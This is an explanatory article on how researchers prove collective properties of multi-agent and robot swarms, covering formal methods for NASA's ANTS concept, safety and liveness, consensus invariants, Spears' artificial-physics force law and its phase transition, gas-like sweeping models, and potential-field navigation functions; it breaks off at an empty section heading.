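# Proving properties of collective behaviour that emerges from simple local agent rules

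## What a guarantee about collective behaviour is

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles, animals or programs in which each member decides for itself what to do next, usually from what it can sense nearby. Bird flocks, motorway traffic and fleets of warehouse robots are all multi-agent systems. Such groups often do things that nobody told any member to do. For example, a flock wheels, or a jam forms on an open road. Researchers in robotics, control theory, physics and computer science have tried to predict this behaviour from the rules the members follow and, where they can, to prove that it will occur.

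The wish for proofs came largely from people who built such groups and could not predict their behaviour. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, animated simulated birds by giving each one three rules, in decreasing order of precedence: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Reynolds scripted no flight paths, and viewers immediately recognised the result as a flock. But success was "difficult to measure objectively", and as deadlines approached Reynolds spent a lot of time on flocks that did not move as intended.

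That is a nuisance in an animation studio, but NASA had more at stake. In the early 2000s its Goddard Space Flight Center was studying a concept mission, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), in which 1,000 spacecraft of about one kilogram each would explore the asteroid belt. Planners expected to lose 60 to 70 per cent of them. About four in five would be workers with one instrument each, and the rest would be leaders, which choose targets, and messengers. After launch, ground controllers might not notice a software error or be able to correct it. Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues argue in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems* that testing beforehand offered limited assurance, because many faults in such a system appear only when messages arrive in a particular order, and the number of joint states to test grows exponentially.

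The NASA team therefore looked at formal methods, which are mathematical notations for specifying a system exactly and reasoning about it. In *A Survey of Formal Methods for Intelligent Swarms*, Rouff, Truszkowski and colleagues (2004) compared the available methods and picked four, and the team wrote partial specifications of a leader spacecraft in each. Communicating Sequential Processes was good at exposing errors in the order of messages but offered no way to evaluate the behaviour of the swarm as a whole. WSCCS, which attaches frequencies and priorities to actions, came closest to predicting group behaviour, but it lacked effective tools for more than two agents and had no memory for tracking the mission's changing goals. X-Machines had that memory but little predictive power. Unity Logic was too simple to express mission goals easily. The team also thought steering by virtual forces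 was very promising, but set it aside as too new. Rouff and colleagues concluded that none of the four methods was sufficient alone, proposed blending them, and left the full specification to future work. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues later noted in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* that the project had carried out no full verification. ANTS is good evidence that engineers wanted proofs about swarms and that the tools of the day were poorly suited to providing them.

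### Agents, rules and emergence

In a proof, an agent is anything that has a state (such as a position, a heading or a stored number) and a rule for choosing its next action. Its neighbours are the agents it can sense or hear from. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues describe robots whose neighbours are the robots within wireless range, so each robot's neighbours change as the robots move.

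A local rule determines an agent's next action from its own state and what it senses or receives from its neighbours. Winfield's robots follow one called the "alpha algorithm". A robot drives forward by default. If its count of neighbours falls below a threshold α, it makes a U-turn, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. When the count rises again, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from collapsing. The robot needs no map and has no information about any robot's position.

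A global property is a statement about the whole group, such as "no two robots collide" or "all end up connected". Vega and Nowzari (2025) define this precisely in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. An observer records the agents' trajectories, computes a few summary quantities from them, and counts the group as showing a behaviour when those quantities fall in a stated region. For example, six agents circling a common centre are "milling" if their average speed is above zero and they all keep the same distance from the centre.

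Emergent behaviour here means a global property that is produced by interaction between agents and is not written into any single agent's rule. The field has no agreed formal definition. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) propose that a property is emergent when the verdict on the whole system differs from the verdicts on its members taken together. They have in mind cases like two agents that must pass through one bottleneck to reach targets in opposite rooms. Each agent can have a plan that would work in an empty building, and the pair can still fail. They attribute such failures to the designer having to split one global specification into individual ones that only approximate it.

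The candidate definition covers failures of this sort well, but it also admits too much. No agent forms a ring on its own, so by this test any ring is emergent, even one that a programmer laid out position by position. Vega and Nowzari raise this problem with a light show in which 400 drones draw a bird. Engineers tend to call it a swarm, but biologists tend to refuse because they care about the process that made the picture. Other writers build surprise into the definition, so that the only way to learn what will emerge is to "press play and find out". Under that definition, behaviour proved in advance would no longer count as emergent. But a proof needs only an exact rule and an exact property, and both can be specified even if the word "emergence" stays vague.

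### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Following an idea of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, they distinguish two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision between two robots, never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer who can prove both kinds can in principle prove any property of single runs.

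Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, which is a condition that every permitted step preserves, and checks that it holds at the start and rules out the bad event. To prove liveness, one needs a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some measure of the distance to the goal keeps falling and cannot fall forever. A finite recording can refute a safety claim but not a liveness claim such as "the swarm will eventually reconnect", because the swarm may reconnect after the recording ends. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", makes the claim a safety property, which a finite recording can refute.

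Designers need both safety and liveness. Winfield and colleagues point out that safety alone does not guarantee that anything will happen. For example, robots with flat batteries avoid collisions without doing any of their task.

### Certain, probable, eventual

Guarantees also vary in strength, as a small calculation from the ANTS study illustrates. Rouff and colleagues modelled a leader spacecraft as moving at random, step by step, between communicating, reasoning and processing data. If the leader is communicating or reasoning, at the next step it communicates with probability 1/2 and reasons or processes data with probability 1/4 each. If it is processing data, it continues or switches to reasoning with probability 1/2 each.

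In this model, a leader certainly never goes straight from processing to communicating, because no run contains that step. A processing leader is not certain to stop, because a run in which it processes forever is possible. However, the chance that it processes for twenty steps without a break is below one in a million, and the chance that it never stops is zero. It is therefore guaranteed with probability one to stop eventually, and guaranteed with high probability to stop within twenty steps.

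Rouff and colleagues calculated that, whatever state the leader starts in, the probability of finding it in each of the three states settles at one third in the long run. This is a poor guide to the near future, because a leader that is processing now has no chance of communicating at the next step and a one in four chance at the step after.

Finally, suppose many leaders behave this way independently of one another. At a late moment, about a third of them will be communicating, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for ten leaders and half a point for ten thousand. This guarantee holds only as the group grows, and it depends on independence, which interacting agents lack. If leaders mostly copy one another's last action, the share communicating may vary as much among ten thousand leaders as among ten.

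### The four parts, and a small proof

Any guarantee consists of a model of the agents, assumptions about their surroundings and timing, a property, and an argument that the model has the property under those assumptions. As Dixon and colleagues stress, a simulation shows what happened on the runs someone tried, whereas a proof, or an exhaustive automated search (model checking), covers every run the model allows. Reasoning about a model makes this coverage possible, but it is also a weakness, because any of the four parts can fail while the others are sound.

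To make the alpha algorithm tractable to check, Winfield and colleagues put the robots on a grid with four headings, let only one robot move at a time, left out collision avoidance and assumed that the swarm starts out connected. Dixon and colleagues let the grid wrap around, so that a robot driving off the east edge reappears in the west. A stray robot that keeps going straight therefore returns to where it started, whereas in an open field it would keep moving away. When a check on such a model fails, someone has to work out by hand whether the algorithm or the abstraction caused the failure.

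The property being proved may also fail to capture the intended behaviour. Winfield and colleagues wanted a swarm in which, from some moment on, every robot always has at least *k* neighbours. This property does not guarantee that the swarm stays together, because a swarm that has broken into separate clusters of *k* + 1 robots also satisfies it. They report that the alpha algorithm can split a swarm this way.

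A short, complete proof illustrates the four parts. The model is a row of agents, each holding a number. At every step, each agent replaces its number with any value between the smallest and largest of its own number and those of its immediate neighbours. The timing assumption is that all agents read current values. The property is that the group's range, its largest number minus its smallest, never grows.

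Let M(t) be the largest number in the group at step t, and m(t) the smallest. An agent's new number is at most the largest in its own neighbourhood, and that is at most M(t), because the neighbourhood is part of the group. This holds for every agent, so M(t+1) ≤ M(t). The same reasoning from below gives m(t+1) ≥ m(t). Subtracting,

M(t+1) − m(t+1) ≤ M(t) − m(t).

The proof only has to cover one step, because the same argument applies to every later step. If five agents hold 2, 9, 4, 4 and 7, no agent will ever hold a number outside the interval from 2 to 9, so that interval is an invariant.

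The proof works for any number of agents and any pattern of neighbours, even if the links change at every step, but it depends on the timing assumption. If two agents holding 0 and 10 both move to 5, the range is zero. If one of them then acts on an old message in which its neighbour still held 10, it may move to 10, and the range grows from 0 to 5. The weaker claim, that no agent leaves the original interval from 0 to 10, still holds when agents act on old messages. A faulty agent that jumps to 1,000 breaks both claims, because it no longer follows the rule in the model.

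Similar arguments hold in the plane, where the interval is replaced by the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the agents. *Come Together* (2019) applies the idea to agents that each move towards all the others. Agents on the edge of the hull can only move along that edge or inwards, so the hull never expands. *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus* (2026) builds on the same idea, measuring disagreement by the greatest distance between any two agents, which is zero exactly when all agree.

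The agents on the line need not end up agreeing. The rule lets an agent choose its own current number, so all five may keep the numbers 2, 9, 4, 4, 7 forever, in which case the range never shrinks. The proof that the range never grows establishes a safety property, so it does not guarantee agreement, which is a liveness property.

Requiring the agents to keep moving does not guarantee consensus either. *On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* (Lorenz and Lorenz, 2008) gives an example with two agents that start at 0 and 1. At step t, each moves towards the other by 1/4ᵗ of the gap between them. After one step they stand at 0.25 and 0.75, and after two at about 0.28 and 0.72. The gap narrows at every step, but the moves shrink so fast that it levels off near 0.42 and the agents never agree. To exclude such cases, Lorenz and Lorenz add a continuity condition and require the group's hull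 to shrink by at least some minimum amount from any arrangement short of agreement. That minimum may depend on the arrangement but not on the time step.

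## Physicomimetic control and predicting a swarm from its force law

William Spears and Diana Gordon (later Diana Spears) introduced the virtual-force method that the ANTS team set aside in 1999, at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their paper, *Using Artificial Physics to Control Agents*, aimed to make a batch of tiny aircraft, dropped together from a canister, spread out into a hexagonal grid that could work as one large radar antenna. The aircraft would have simple sensors and primitive processors, so the local rule had to be simple too. Each aircraft computes the forces that its neighbours would exert if they were all particles under an invented law of physics, then moves as those forces would push it. This kind of control is called physicomimetics, or artificial physics. It appeals to people who want guarantees because physicists have long experience of predicting the behaviour of many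 particles from the force between two.

### The force law

Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, developed the method in detail. Each agent measures the distance r and the bearing of every neighbour within 1.5R, where R is the spacing the designer wants. A neighbour closer than R pushes the agent away, and a neighbour between R and 1.5R pulls it closer. Anything beyond 1.5R has no effect. If all agents have a mass of one, the strength of the push or pull is

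F = G/rᵖ, up to a maximum of Fₘₐₓ.

The constant G sets the overall strength of the force (it is unrelated to real gravity), and p sets how quickly the force weakens with distance. Fₘₐₓ caps the force because a real robot's acceleration is limited. At each time step, the agent adds up the forces, adjusts its velocity, loses some speed to friction and moves.

In the standard settings, R = 50, p = 2, Fₘₐₓ = 1 and G = 1,200. A neighbour at distance 60 pulls with a force of 1,200/3,600, or one third. A neighbour at distance 40 pushes with a force of 0.75. At distance 30 the formula gives 1.33, so the push is capped at 1.

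The hexagons follow from the spacing R between neighbouring agents. When two agents are R apart, a third agent at distance R from both completes an equilateral triangle. Exactly six such triangles fit around one agent, so its neighbours form a hexagon. The next nearest agents in this lattice are √3R away, or about 1.73R, which is beyond the sensing limit of 1.5R. No agent has to count its neighbours or measure the angles between them.

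Spears and colleagues simulated 200 agents that started in a tight cloud. After 1,000 time steps the agents had formed a reasonably good hexagonal lattice, but most lattice points held more than one agent, with an average cluster size of about 2.5. Spears and Gordon had seen this clustering in 1999 and wrote that they "had not expected" it. The extra agents turned out to be useful as spares. When Spears and colleagues removed 50 of 99 agents at random, the lattice shrank but kept its structure.

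When they slowly lowered G in a settled swarm, the average cluster size hardly changed until G reached about 700, and by 600 every agent stood alone. This was the second surprise, because they had expected the clusters to shrink steadily. An abrupt change when a parameter of the local rule passes a critical value is called a phase transition. The 1999 paper reported the collapse without explaining it.

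### Predicting when the clusters break up

The explanation compares two forces at one lattice point. Suppose agents A and B are both at the centre of a hexagon with one agent at each corner, and A drifts slightly outwards along a line midway between two corners.

B is almost on top of A, so it pushes A outwards with the full force Fₘₐₓ. The two corner agents ahead of A are now slightly closer than R, so they push it back. The two behind it are slightly farther than R, so they pull it back. Each of these four acts with a force of about G/Rᵖ, at 30° to A's path, so the part of the force along the path is √3/2 of that. The last two corners lie at right angles to the path and contribute nothing. The total force holding A in the cluster is therefore

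4 × (√3/2) × G/Rᵖ = 2√3 G/Rᵖ.

The cluster breaks when this falls below Fₘₐₓ. Setting the two equal gives the critical value

Gₜ = Fₘₐₓ Rᵖ / (2√3).

For the standard settings, Gₜ = 2,500/3.46 = 722. At G = 1,200 the inward force is 1.66 against an outward force of 1, so the pair stays together. At G = 600 the inward force is 0.83, so the pair separates.

To test the formula, Spears and colleagues let 200 agents settle at a high G, lowered it gradually, and noted the value at which the average cluster size fell below 1.5. They did this ten times for each of eighteen settings. Some of the averages were:

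| R | p | Fₘₐₓ | Predicted Gₜ | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1 | 36 | 35 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1 | 102 | 96 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 722 | 687 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 5,780 | 5,630 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 5,100 | 5,010 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 289,000 | 291,000 |

Every observed value was within 6 per cent of the prediction. (The paper prints the exponent 2.5 as 2.0, but the figures only fit 2.5.)

The number of agents does not appear in the formula because forces stop at 1.5R. Only B and the six corner agents act on A, so adding an agent anywhere else does not change the force on A. This is useful to a designer whose swarm may gain or lose members. However, the reported test used only one group size, so the claim that group size does not matter is supported only by the argument that forces have a limited range.

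The formula is also an unproved prediction. It assumes one agent at each corner, although the simulated lattice points held 2.5 on average. If each corner held two agents, the same calculation would double the inward force and halve the critical value to 361. The swarms broke up near 722, which suggests that one agent per corner is the right case to analyse, but the experiment was needed to show this. The derivation also depends on the force jumping at distance R from a push of G/Rᵖ to an equally strong pull. If the force fell smoothly to zero at R, the corner agents would barely resist a small movement, and two agents could not stay on the same spot.

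### Choosing G from the starting energy

Spears and colleagues also asked which G produces the best lattice. They examined the swarm's potential energy, the work needed to push the agents into their starting positions against the virtual forces. Once the agents are released, this energy turns into motion, and friction gradually removes it. In simulations, swarms that started with more potential energy built larger and better lattices. Spears and colleagues suggest that the extra momentum helps agents escape arrangements that are only locally good.

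The energy is easy to calculate for two agents on the same spot when p = 2. Imagine bringing them together from a distance of 1.5R. Down to distance R they attract each other, which yields energy of G/(3R). After that they repel, and the force reaches its cap at distance √(G/Fₘₐₓ). Pushing them to that distance takes work of √(GFₘₐₓ) − G/R, and closing the remaining gap takes another √(GFₘₐₓ). The total is

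V = 2√(GFₘₐₓ) − 4G/(3R).

As G increases, the first term grows with the square root of G and the second in proportion to G, so the energy rises and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at G = (9/16) Fₘₐₓ R², which is 1,406 for the standard settings. N agents that all start at one point form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each with energy V, so the peak is at the same G for any group size.

In the simulations, where the starting cloud had some width, the energy peaked at a G of about 1,300, within the range of 1,200 to 1,400 that had produced the best lattices. For p = 3, the predicted peak was at G = 64,429 and the simulated one was at about 65,000. The location of the energy peak can therefore be calculated, but its link to lattice quality is an observed correlation.

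A designer can use the two results together to set G. It should be about 0.9Gₜ for agents that stand alone and about 1.8Gₜ, close to the energy peak, for the best clustered lattice. Higher values give fewer and larger clusters: 29 at G = 1,200, 16 at 2,400 and 7 at 4,800. At 5,625 the cap applies over the whole sensing range, so increasing G further has no effect, and the 200 agents collapse into four clusters.

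The setting also affects how a swarm moves towards a goal. Below Gₜ the agents flow around obstacles like a liquid. Near the energy peak they move like a solid, and the formation rotates around an obstacle, stretches, or breaks and rejoins. Spears and colleagues warn that broken pieces can become permanently separated from the main group, and that some obstacle layouts, such as dead ends, require memory and planning that the force law lacks.

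### Flawed lattices and collisions

Neither formula predicts whether the whole lattice will line up. To measure alignment, Spears and colleagues took pairs of agents 2R apart and compared the directions of the lines joining them. In a perfect hexagonal lattice these directions differ by multiples of 60°, so the error is the deviation from the nearest multiple. The error averages 15° when agents are scattered at random, and the final error averaged 5.6° over 40 runs.

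Square lattices did worse. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, so an agent needs a way to tell a diagonal neighbour from an adjacent one. Spears and colleagues gave each agent one of two labels, called "spins". Agents with different spins settle at distance R and agents with the same spin at √2R. A similar balance of forces gives Gₜ = Fₘₐₓ Rᵖ/(2√2 + 2), again accurate to within 7 per cent. But the average orientation error was 12.8°, compared with 22.5° for a random scatter. The agents had formed good patches of square lattice that pointed in different directions. An agent inside a patch cannot detect this, because all the agents within its sensing range are correctly arranged.

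The repair was to make an agent that is very close to another flip its spin with a small probability. It then no longer fits in its cluster and tends to move to a gap elsewhere. This cut the average error to 4.9°, but the standard deviation was 6.0°, so some runs still ended with large flaws. Giusti (2025), in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, retested the force law on square lattices in a simplified model without inertia. Even with G and Fₘₐₓ tuned, the swarm rarely met Giusti's target for angular error.

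Collisions are a more serious gap. Spears and colleagues left them out of the model and relied on lower-level software to avoid them, reasoning that small ground robots can tolerate a bump but aircraft cannot. Strong repulsion helps, but because it is capped, enough pressure can always force two agents together. The clusters are an example, since they put several simulated agents in one place, where aircraft would collide.

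Giusti's thesis gives conditions under which virtual forces prevent collisions. Either pushing two agents onto the same spot must take infinite energy, or the swarm must start close to a finished lattice with less energy than a collision would need. A capped force fails the first condition, and a swarm just released from a canister fails the second. Giusti also proved that triangular lattices (which Spears and colleagues call hexagonal) are stable against small disturbances if the force vanishes at distance R. The Spears law does not vanish there, so this proof does not directly cover it. In Giusti's simulations of 100 agents in the plane, every swarm recovered when the initial displacements were below a quarter of the lattice spacing. A proof for square lattices is still missing.

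Removing the cap on the force gives a stronger theoretical result. In *Distributed Attraction-Repulsion Potential for Multi-Agent Formation Control*, Ban, Djouadi and Tomsovic (2026) used the Lennard-Jones force, a standard model of the force between molecules, which grows without limit as two agents approach. They proved that the distance between any two agents always stays above a positive minimum. However, no motor can deliver an unlimited force, and the minimum falls as the group grows. For a hundred agents with a total starting energy of about zero, their formula gives a minimum of about half the distance at which two agents just touch, so the theorem ensures that the agents' centres never coincide but does not rule out contact between their bodies. Ban and colleagues also showed that agents that do not drift apart must come to rest, though possibly in the wrong formation, such as three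 agents in a line instead of a triangle.

### Seven robots

Spears and colleagues tried the method on seven robots built from inexpensive kits. Each robot had infrared distance sensors on a rotating head and took about 22 seconds to scan its surroundings, compute the force and move. They wanted a spacing of 23 inches, for which the critical value Gₜ is 153. They used the theory to choose G = 270, or about 1.8Gₜ, the recommended setting for clustered lattices.

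From random starting positions, the robots formed a hexagon in all ten runs, taking about seven cycles on average. The final distances between neighbours ranged from 20.5 to 26 inches, a spread only slightly larger than the sensor error. In a second experiment, light sensors added a pull towards a window. The hexagon moved about a foot towards it in 13 cycles, with similar accuracy in all ten runs.

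These trials show that the theory can give a working value of G for real robots without a long search. They help little with the harder questions, because a single hexagon has no distant parts that could be misaligned, and tests with seven robots cannot show whether group size matters.

### Swarms that behave like a gas

A lattice is a poor formation for searching a street with large buildings. The swarm splits around a building, and the two halves can no longer sense each other, so they leave the area behind it uncovered. *Two Formal Gas Models For Multi-Agent Sweeping and Obstacle Avoidance*, by Kerr, Spears and colleagues, therefore compares two simulated models in which agents spread out like a gas as they sweep along a corridor.

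The first model keeps the force law but makes every force between agents repulsive and removes friction. A constant force pulls the agents towards the far end of the corridor. The second model comes from kinetic theory, which explains a gas through the random motion of its molecules. Each agent travels in a straight line until it has a virtual collision, then takes a new velocity chosen partly at random. The corridor's virtual walls move forwards and drag along the agents that hit them.

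Kerr and colleagues derived three predictions for each model and tested them in simulation:

- **Speed towards the goal.** In the force model, a constant pull g on an agent of mass one gives a speed of gt after time t, and the error was about 1 per cent. For the kinetic model they tested a version with one moving wall, in which speed should rise in a straight line from zero at the fixed wall to the speed of the moving one. The error was below 20 per cent.
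- **Coverage.** Agents released in a closed box should spread out evenly. Both models matched this to within 20 per cent, and the force model improved as more agents joined.
- **Average speed.** In the force model all the starting energy becomes motion, which gives a mean squared speed of (N − 1)V, where V is again the energy of one pair. In the kinetic model the average speed is √(πkT/2m), where m is the agent's mass, k is a physical constant and T is a "temperature" that the designer chooses. The errors were below 6 and 10 per cent.

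The force model's speed formula depends on group size, unlike the formula for Gₜ. All the agents start within range of one another, so each extra agent adds energy to the rest.

None of these tests included obstacles, which were the reason for using a gas. In separate runs with obstacles, both gases covered the ground behind buildings far better than the lattice did, but they failed in different ways. An agent in the force model could stop where the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of a wall cancelled out, so Kerr and colleagues added a rule that rotates the repulsion by 45°. The agents also could not enter a narrow gap, because the repulsion from its two sides was stronger than the attraction of the goal. In the kinetic model, the last agents in the group could bounce backwards off an obstacle, with no agents behind them to knock them forwards. A hybrid, with forces near obstacles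 and random collisions between agents, got more of the group past the obstacles sooner, but it also failed at narrow gaps.

According to Kerr and colleagues, random motion makes individual robots hard for an enemy to predict, but it also makes the swarm's averages less exact, especially with only a few hundred robots.

### Robots that cannot move in every direction

The early simulations treated each robot as a point that can move in any direction at any moment, but a car cannot move sideways and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. In *Robotic Swarms as Solids, Liquids and Gasses*, Apker and Potter (2012) of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the method began, wrote that this model had led to "unrealistic performance expectations". Spears and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. Their robots could turn on the spot, and they described the force law as a source of waypoints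 to which other software would have to steer the robot.

Ellis and Wiegand, in *Actuation Constraints and Artificial Physics Control*, had measured the effect in 2008 by rerunning the standard hexagonal settings with 100 agents that could turn only by a limited angle at each step. On this one task, the swarm still settled in every case, even though under this limit it no longer meets all the conditions of the earlier stability analysis. It settled faster than before because the agents slowed down in order to turn. The lattices were slightly but measurably worse, and the exact turning limit made little difference.

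Moving in formation is impaired much more. Apker, Potter and colleagues replaced the point with a "dumbbell" agent that has one virtual particle at the front and another at the back. Forces on the two particles change the robot's speed and turn it, and a virtual torque can turn it further. The controller keeps the speed and turning commands within the vehicle's limits. Five or more of these agents in formation could follow a target only at less than 2 per cent of a single agent's top speed. When each agent also matched its neighbours' heading, as Reynolds's simulated birds do, the formation could travel at full speed.

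Apker and Potter also dealt with noisy sensors. A force that changes steeply around the desired spacing produces a regular lattice, but it also makes agents move in response to small measurement errors, which disturbs their neighbours. They therefore allowed a small zone around the resting position in which an agent can shift without affecting the others. The zone's width is the smallest force worth responding to, divided by the steepness of the force. For vehicles that cannot stop, or that do not know their position well, they recommend a gas-like mode that controls only the heading. They concluded that realistic limits make the lattice less regular but the predictions more useful.

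### Recent work

Researchers still borrow from physics, but they now tend to predict a swarm's density or average motion instead of each robot's position. In *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior in Ants, Physical Systems*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tracked wood ants on a narrow wooden road and found that the ants' speeds followed a mixture of two distributions of the kind that describes a gas. The team then programmed robots that did not communicate to choose speeds at random from a similar distribution with an adjustable temperature. When the robots pushed against movable walls, pressure and volume were related much as in an ideal gas.

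In another experiment the robots moved an object towards a light. Robots in the lit area in front of the object had a high temperature, and those in its shadow had a low one. Larger groups, of up to 1,200 robots, moved the object farther and faster. Yin and colleagues measured this effect but did not derive a bound on how often the task might fail.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, start from the density of the swarm, ρ, at each place and time. In their model the density changes for three reasons: robots travel towards goals, they spread out from crowded areas, and they switch between tasks such as searching and returning home. The first two give each robot the velocity

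v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ,

where u is a weighted sum of virtual forces, D sets how strongly robots avoid crowds, and ∇ρ points towards higher density. A neural network on each robot chooses the weights, D and the rate of switching from what the robot senses. Jin and colleagues tested the system on foraging, moving in formation, and search and rescue, in simulation and with small wheeled robots.

The network can adapt to situations nobody has derived a formula for, but this makes the swarm harder to predict. The robots' motion matches the density equation exactly only in the limit of a continuous swarm, and real robots have to estimate the density around them. A penalty during training discourages departures from the equation but doesn't rule them out. Spears and colleagues could calculate a critical value of G before running any robots because G was a constant they had chosen. In the newer system,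 the corresponding parameters keep changing with what each robot senses.

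## Potential fields and safety filters

Physicomimetic forces set the spacing between agents, but most robots must also reach a goal. An older method uses an artificial potential, which assigns each position a number that is low at the goal and high near obstacles. The robot's local rule is to move toward lower potential. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, credit Oussama Khatib with pioneering this way of avoiding obstacles. Khatib's main paper on it appeared in 1986.

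### Why a robot that moves downhill must settle

Let U be the potential and ∇U its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest climb. The rule sets the robot's velocity to −∇U. The potential at the robot's position then changes at the rate

dU/dt = ∇U · velocity = −|∇U|².

This is never positive, so the robot never moves to a higher potential. If the potential grows without limit near an obstacle, this gives a safety property, because the robot can't reach the obstacle without rising above its starting potential. A kind of liveness also follows, because the potential has a lowest value and so can't keep falling at a steady rate. The slope under the robot must therefore fade to zero, and if the points with zero slope (stationary points) are isolated, the robot settles at one of them. The same guarantee holds for a heavy robot that overshoots, because friction drains its total energy.

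The goal should be a stationary point, but nothing in the argument makes it the only one.

### A trap in front of an open gap

Suppose the goal is at (0,0) with potential (x² + y²)/2, so the pull on the robot equals its distance from the goal. Small obstacles at (2,1) and (2,−1) each add 5/d to the potential, where d is the robot's distance from that obstacle. The robot starts at (6,0) and drives along the x-axis towards the gap between the obstacles, which is two units wide.

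On the axis the sideways pushes of the two obstacles cancel, and the backward pushes add up to

10(x − 2) / [(x − 2)² + 1]^(3/2).

At x = 4 the pull is 4 and the push is 1.8, so the robot advances. At x = 3 the pull is 3 and the push is 3.5, so a robot there would retreat. The two balance near x = 3.18, where the robot stops. The potential curves upwards in every direction from that point (its second derivative is about 3.0 along the axis and 1.7 across it), so the point is a local minimum and a nudge doesn't free the robot. The potential there is 11.5, and the robot would have to climb to 12.2 to get through the gap.

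The safety half of the proof still holds. The robot started at a potential of 20.4, so it can never come within 0.24 units of either obstacle.

The obstacles also shift the robot's resting point away from the goal. A robot that starts on the axis beyond the gap stops at about (−0.97, 0), because the obstacles still repel it at the goal, (0, 0). Switching off the repulsion at distances above 2 fixes this, since the goal is 2.24 units from each obstacle. But the trap is only 1.55 units from each, so it remains. Reducing the obstacles' strength from 5 to 3 removes the trap, but a designer would need to know the layout in advance to choose that number. The same problem kept Kerr and colleagues' force-driven gas out of narrow gaps. The problem was so common in robotics that Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, called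 earlier potential functions a poor heuristic for finding a path.

### Navigation functions

Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, gave arguments that a potential with only one minimum should exist for any bounded region of the plane with fixed obstacles. A year later Rimon and Koditschek constructed one for a round room containing any number of round obstacles. They called it a navigation function:

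φ = γ / (γᵏ + β)^(1/k).

Here γ is the squared distance to the goal, and β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. An obstacle's factor is the squared distance from its centre minus its squared radius, so the factor is zero at the obstacle's surface. Therefore φ is 0 at the goal, 1 on every surface, and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. The whole number k is a tuning parameter.

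Rimon and Koditschek proved that if the goal is in open space and the obstacles touch neither each other nor the wall, then the goal is the only local minimum of φ for every k above some threshold. Raising k strengthens the attraction relative to the repulsion, which moves all other stationary points close to the obstacles' surfaces. A robot at such a point, on the side of a round obstacle farthest from the goal, can always lower φ by sliding sideways, because the surface curves towards the goal. The point is therefore a saddle, a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another.

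The example above shows the effect if each obstacle has a radius of 0.5 and the outer wall is at distance 5 from the goal. With k = 2, a robot on the x-axis stops at x = 3.83, but this point is now a saddle, so even the slightest sideways displacement grows until the robot leaves. With k = 3, the goal is the only stationary point on the axis, and the robot drives through the gap.

No choice of k removes all the saddles. Wei, Chen and Tanner recall in *Navigation Functions with Moving Destinations and Obstacles* that, in the plane, any potential of this kind has at least one extra stationary point for each obstacle. Some of the robots that start behind an obstacle must pass it on the left and others on the right. Under a smooth rule, a line divides the two groups, and a robot that starts exactly on that line ends up at the saddle. Such lines have no area, so a robot with a randomly chosen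 start has zero probability of starting on one. The full result, given by Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, is that the robot never leaves the free space and reaches the goal from almost every start. According to Rimon and Koditschek, no smooth rule that stays fixed over time can do better.

### How much of the map the robot needs

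The method needs far more information than a local rule normally has. β is the product of every obstacle's factor, so an obstacle on the far side of the room affects the robot's motion everywhere. The robot must know the centre and radius of each obstacle, its own position and the goal, and someone must choose k for that particular layout. In 1990 Rimon and Koditschek extended the method to much more complicated shapes by mathematically deforming them into round ones, but the robot then needed a formula for every component shape and a record of which shapes overlap. They called the assumption of perfect prior information "obviously unrealistic".

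Paternain and colleagues relaxed it. Their robot climbs a wooded hill without knowing where the top is, measuring the slope under it and including only nearby trees in its potential. It still has to work out the whole shape of a tree from the part it can see, for example by fitting a circle to the trunk. Their proof also allows other convex obstacles, but a nearly flat wall just in front of the goal can create a local minimum, because sliding along the wall brings the robot little closer to the goal. A long, thin obstacle therefore has to be farther from the goal than a round one.

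The most recent extension concerns buildings, where beams and columns meet. In *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, Lang and Rimon (2026) proved the single-minimum result for spheres and cylinders in three dimensions, including some that intersect. Multiplying the factors of two intersecting obstacles fails because it produces a curve of false stationary points where their surfaces meet, so Lang and Rimon merge the two factors into one smooth function. They allow two cylinders to cross only if the cylinders have equal radii and their axes meet at right angles.

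They exclude places where three obstacles meet. No direction is parallel to all three surfaces in such a corner, so a local minimum can form. Where only two surfaces meet, a robot can still escape by sliding along the seam. Their simulations included a room with ten randomly placed obstacles and one with a truss, but a robot in an ordinary room with corners would need a further method, such as dividing the space into simpler parts.

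### When the obstacles are other robots

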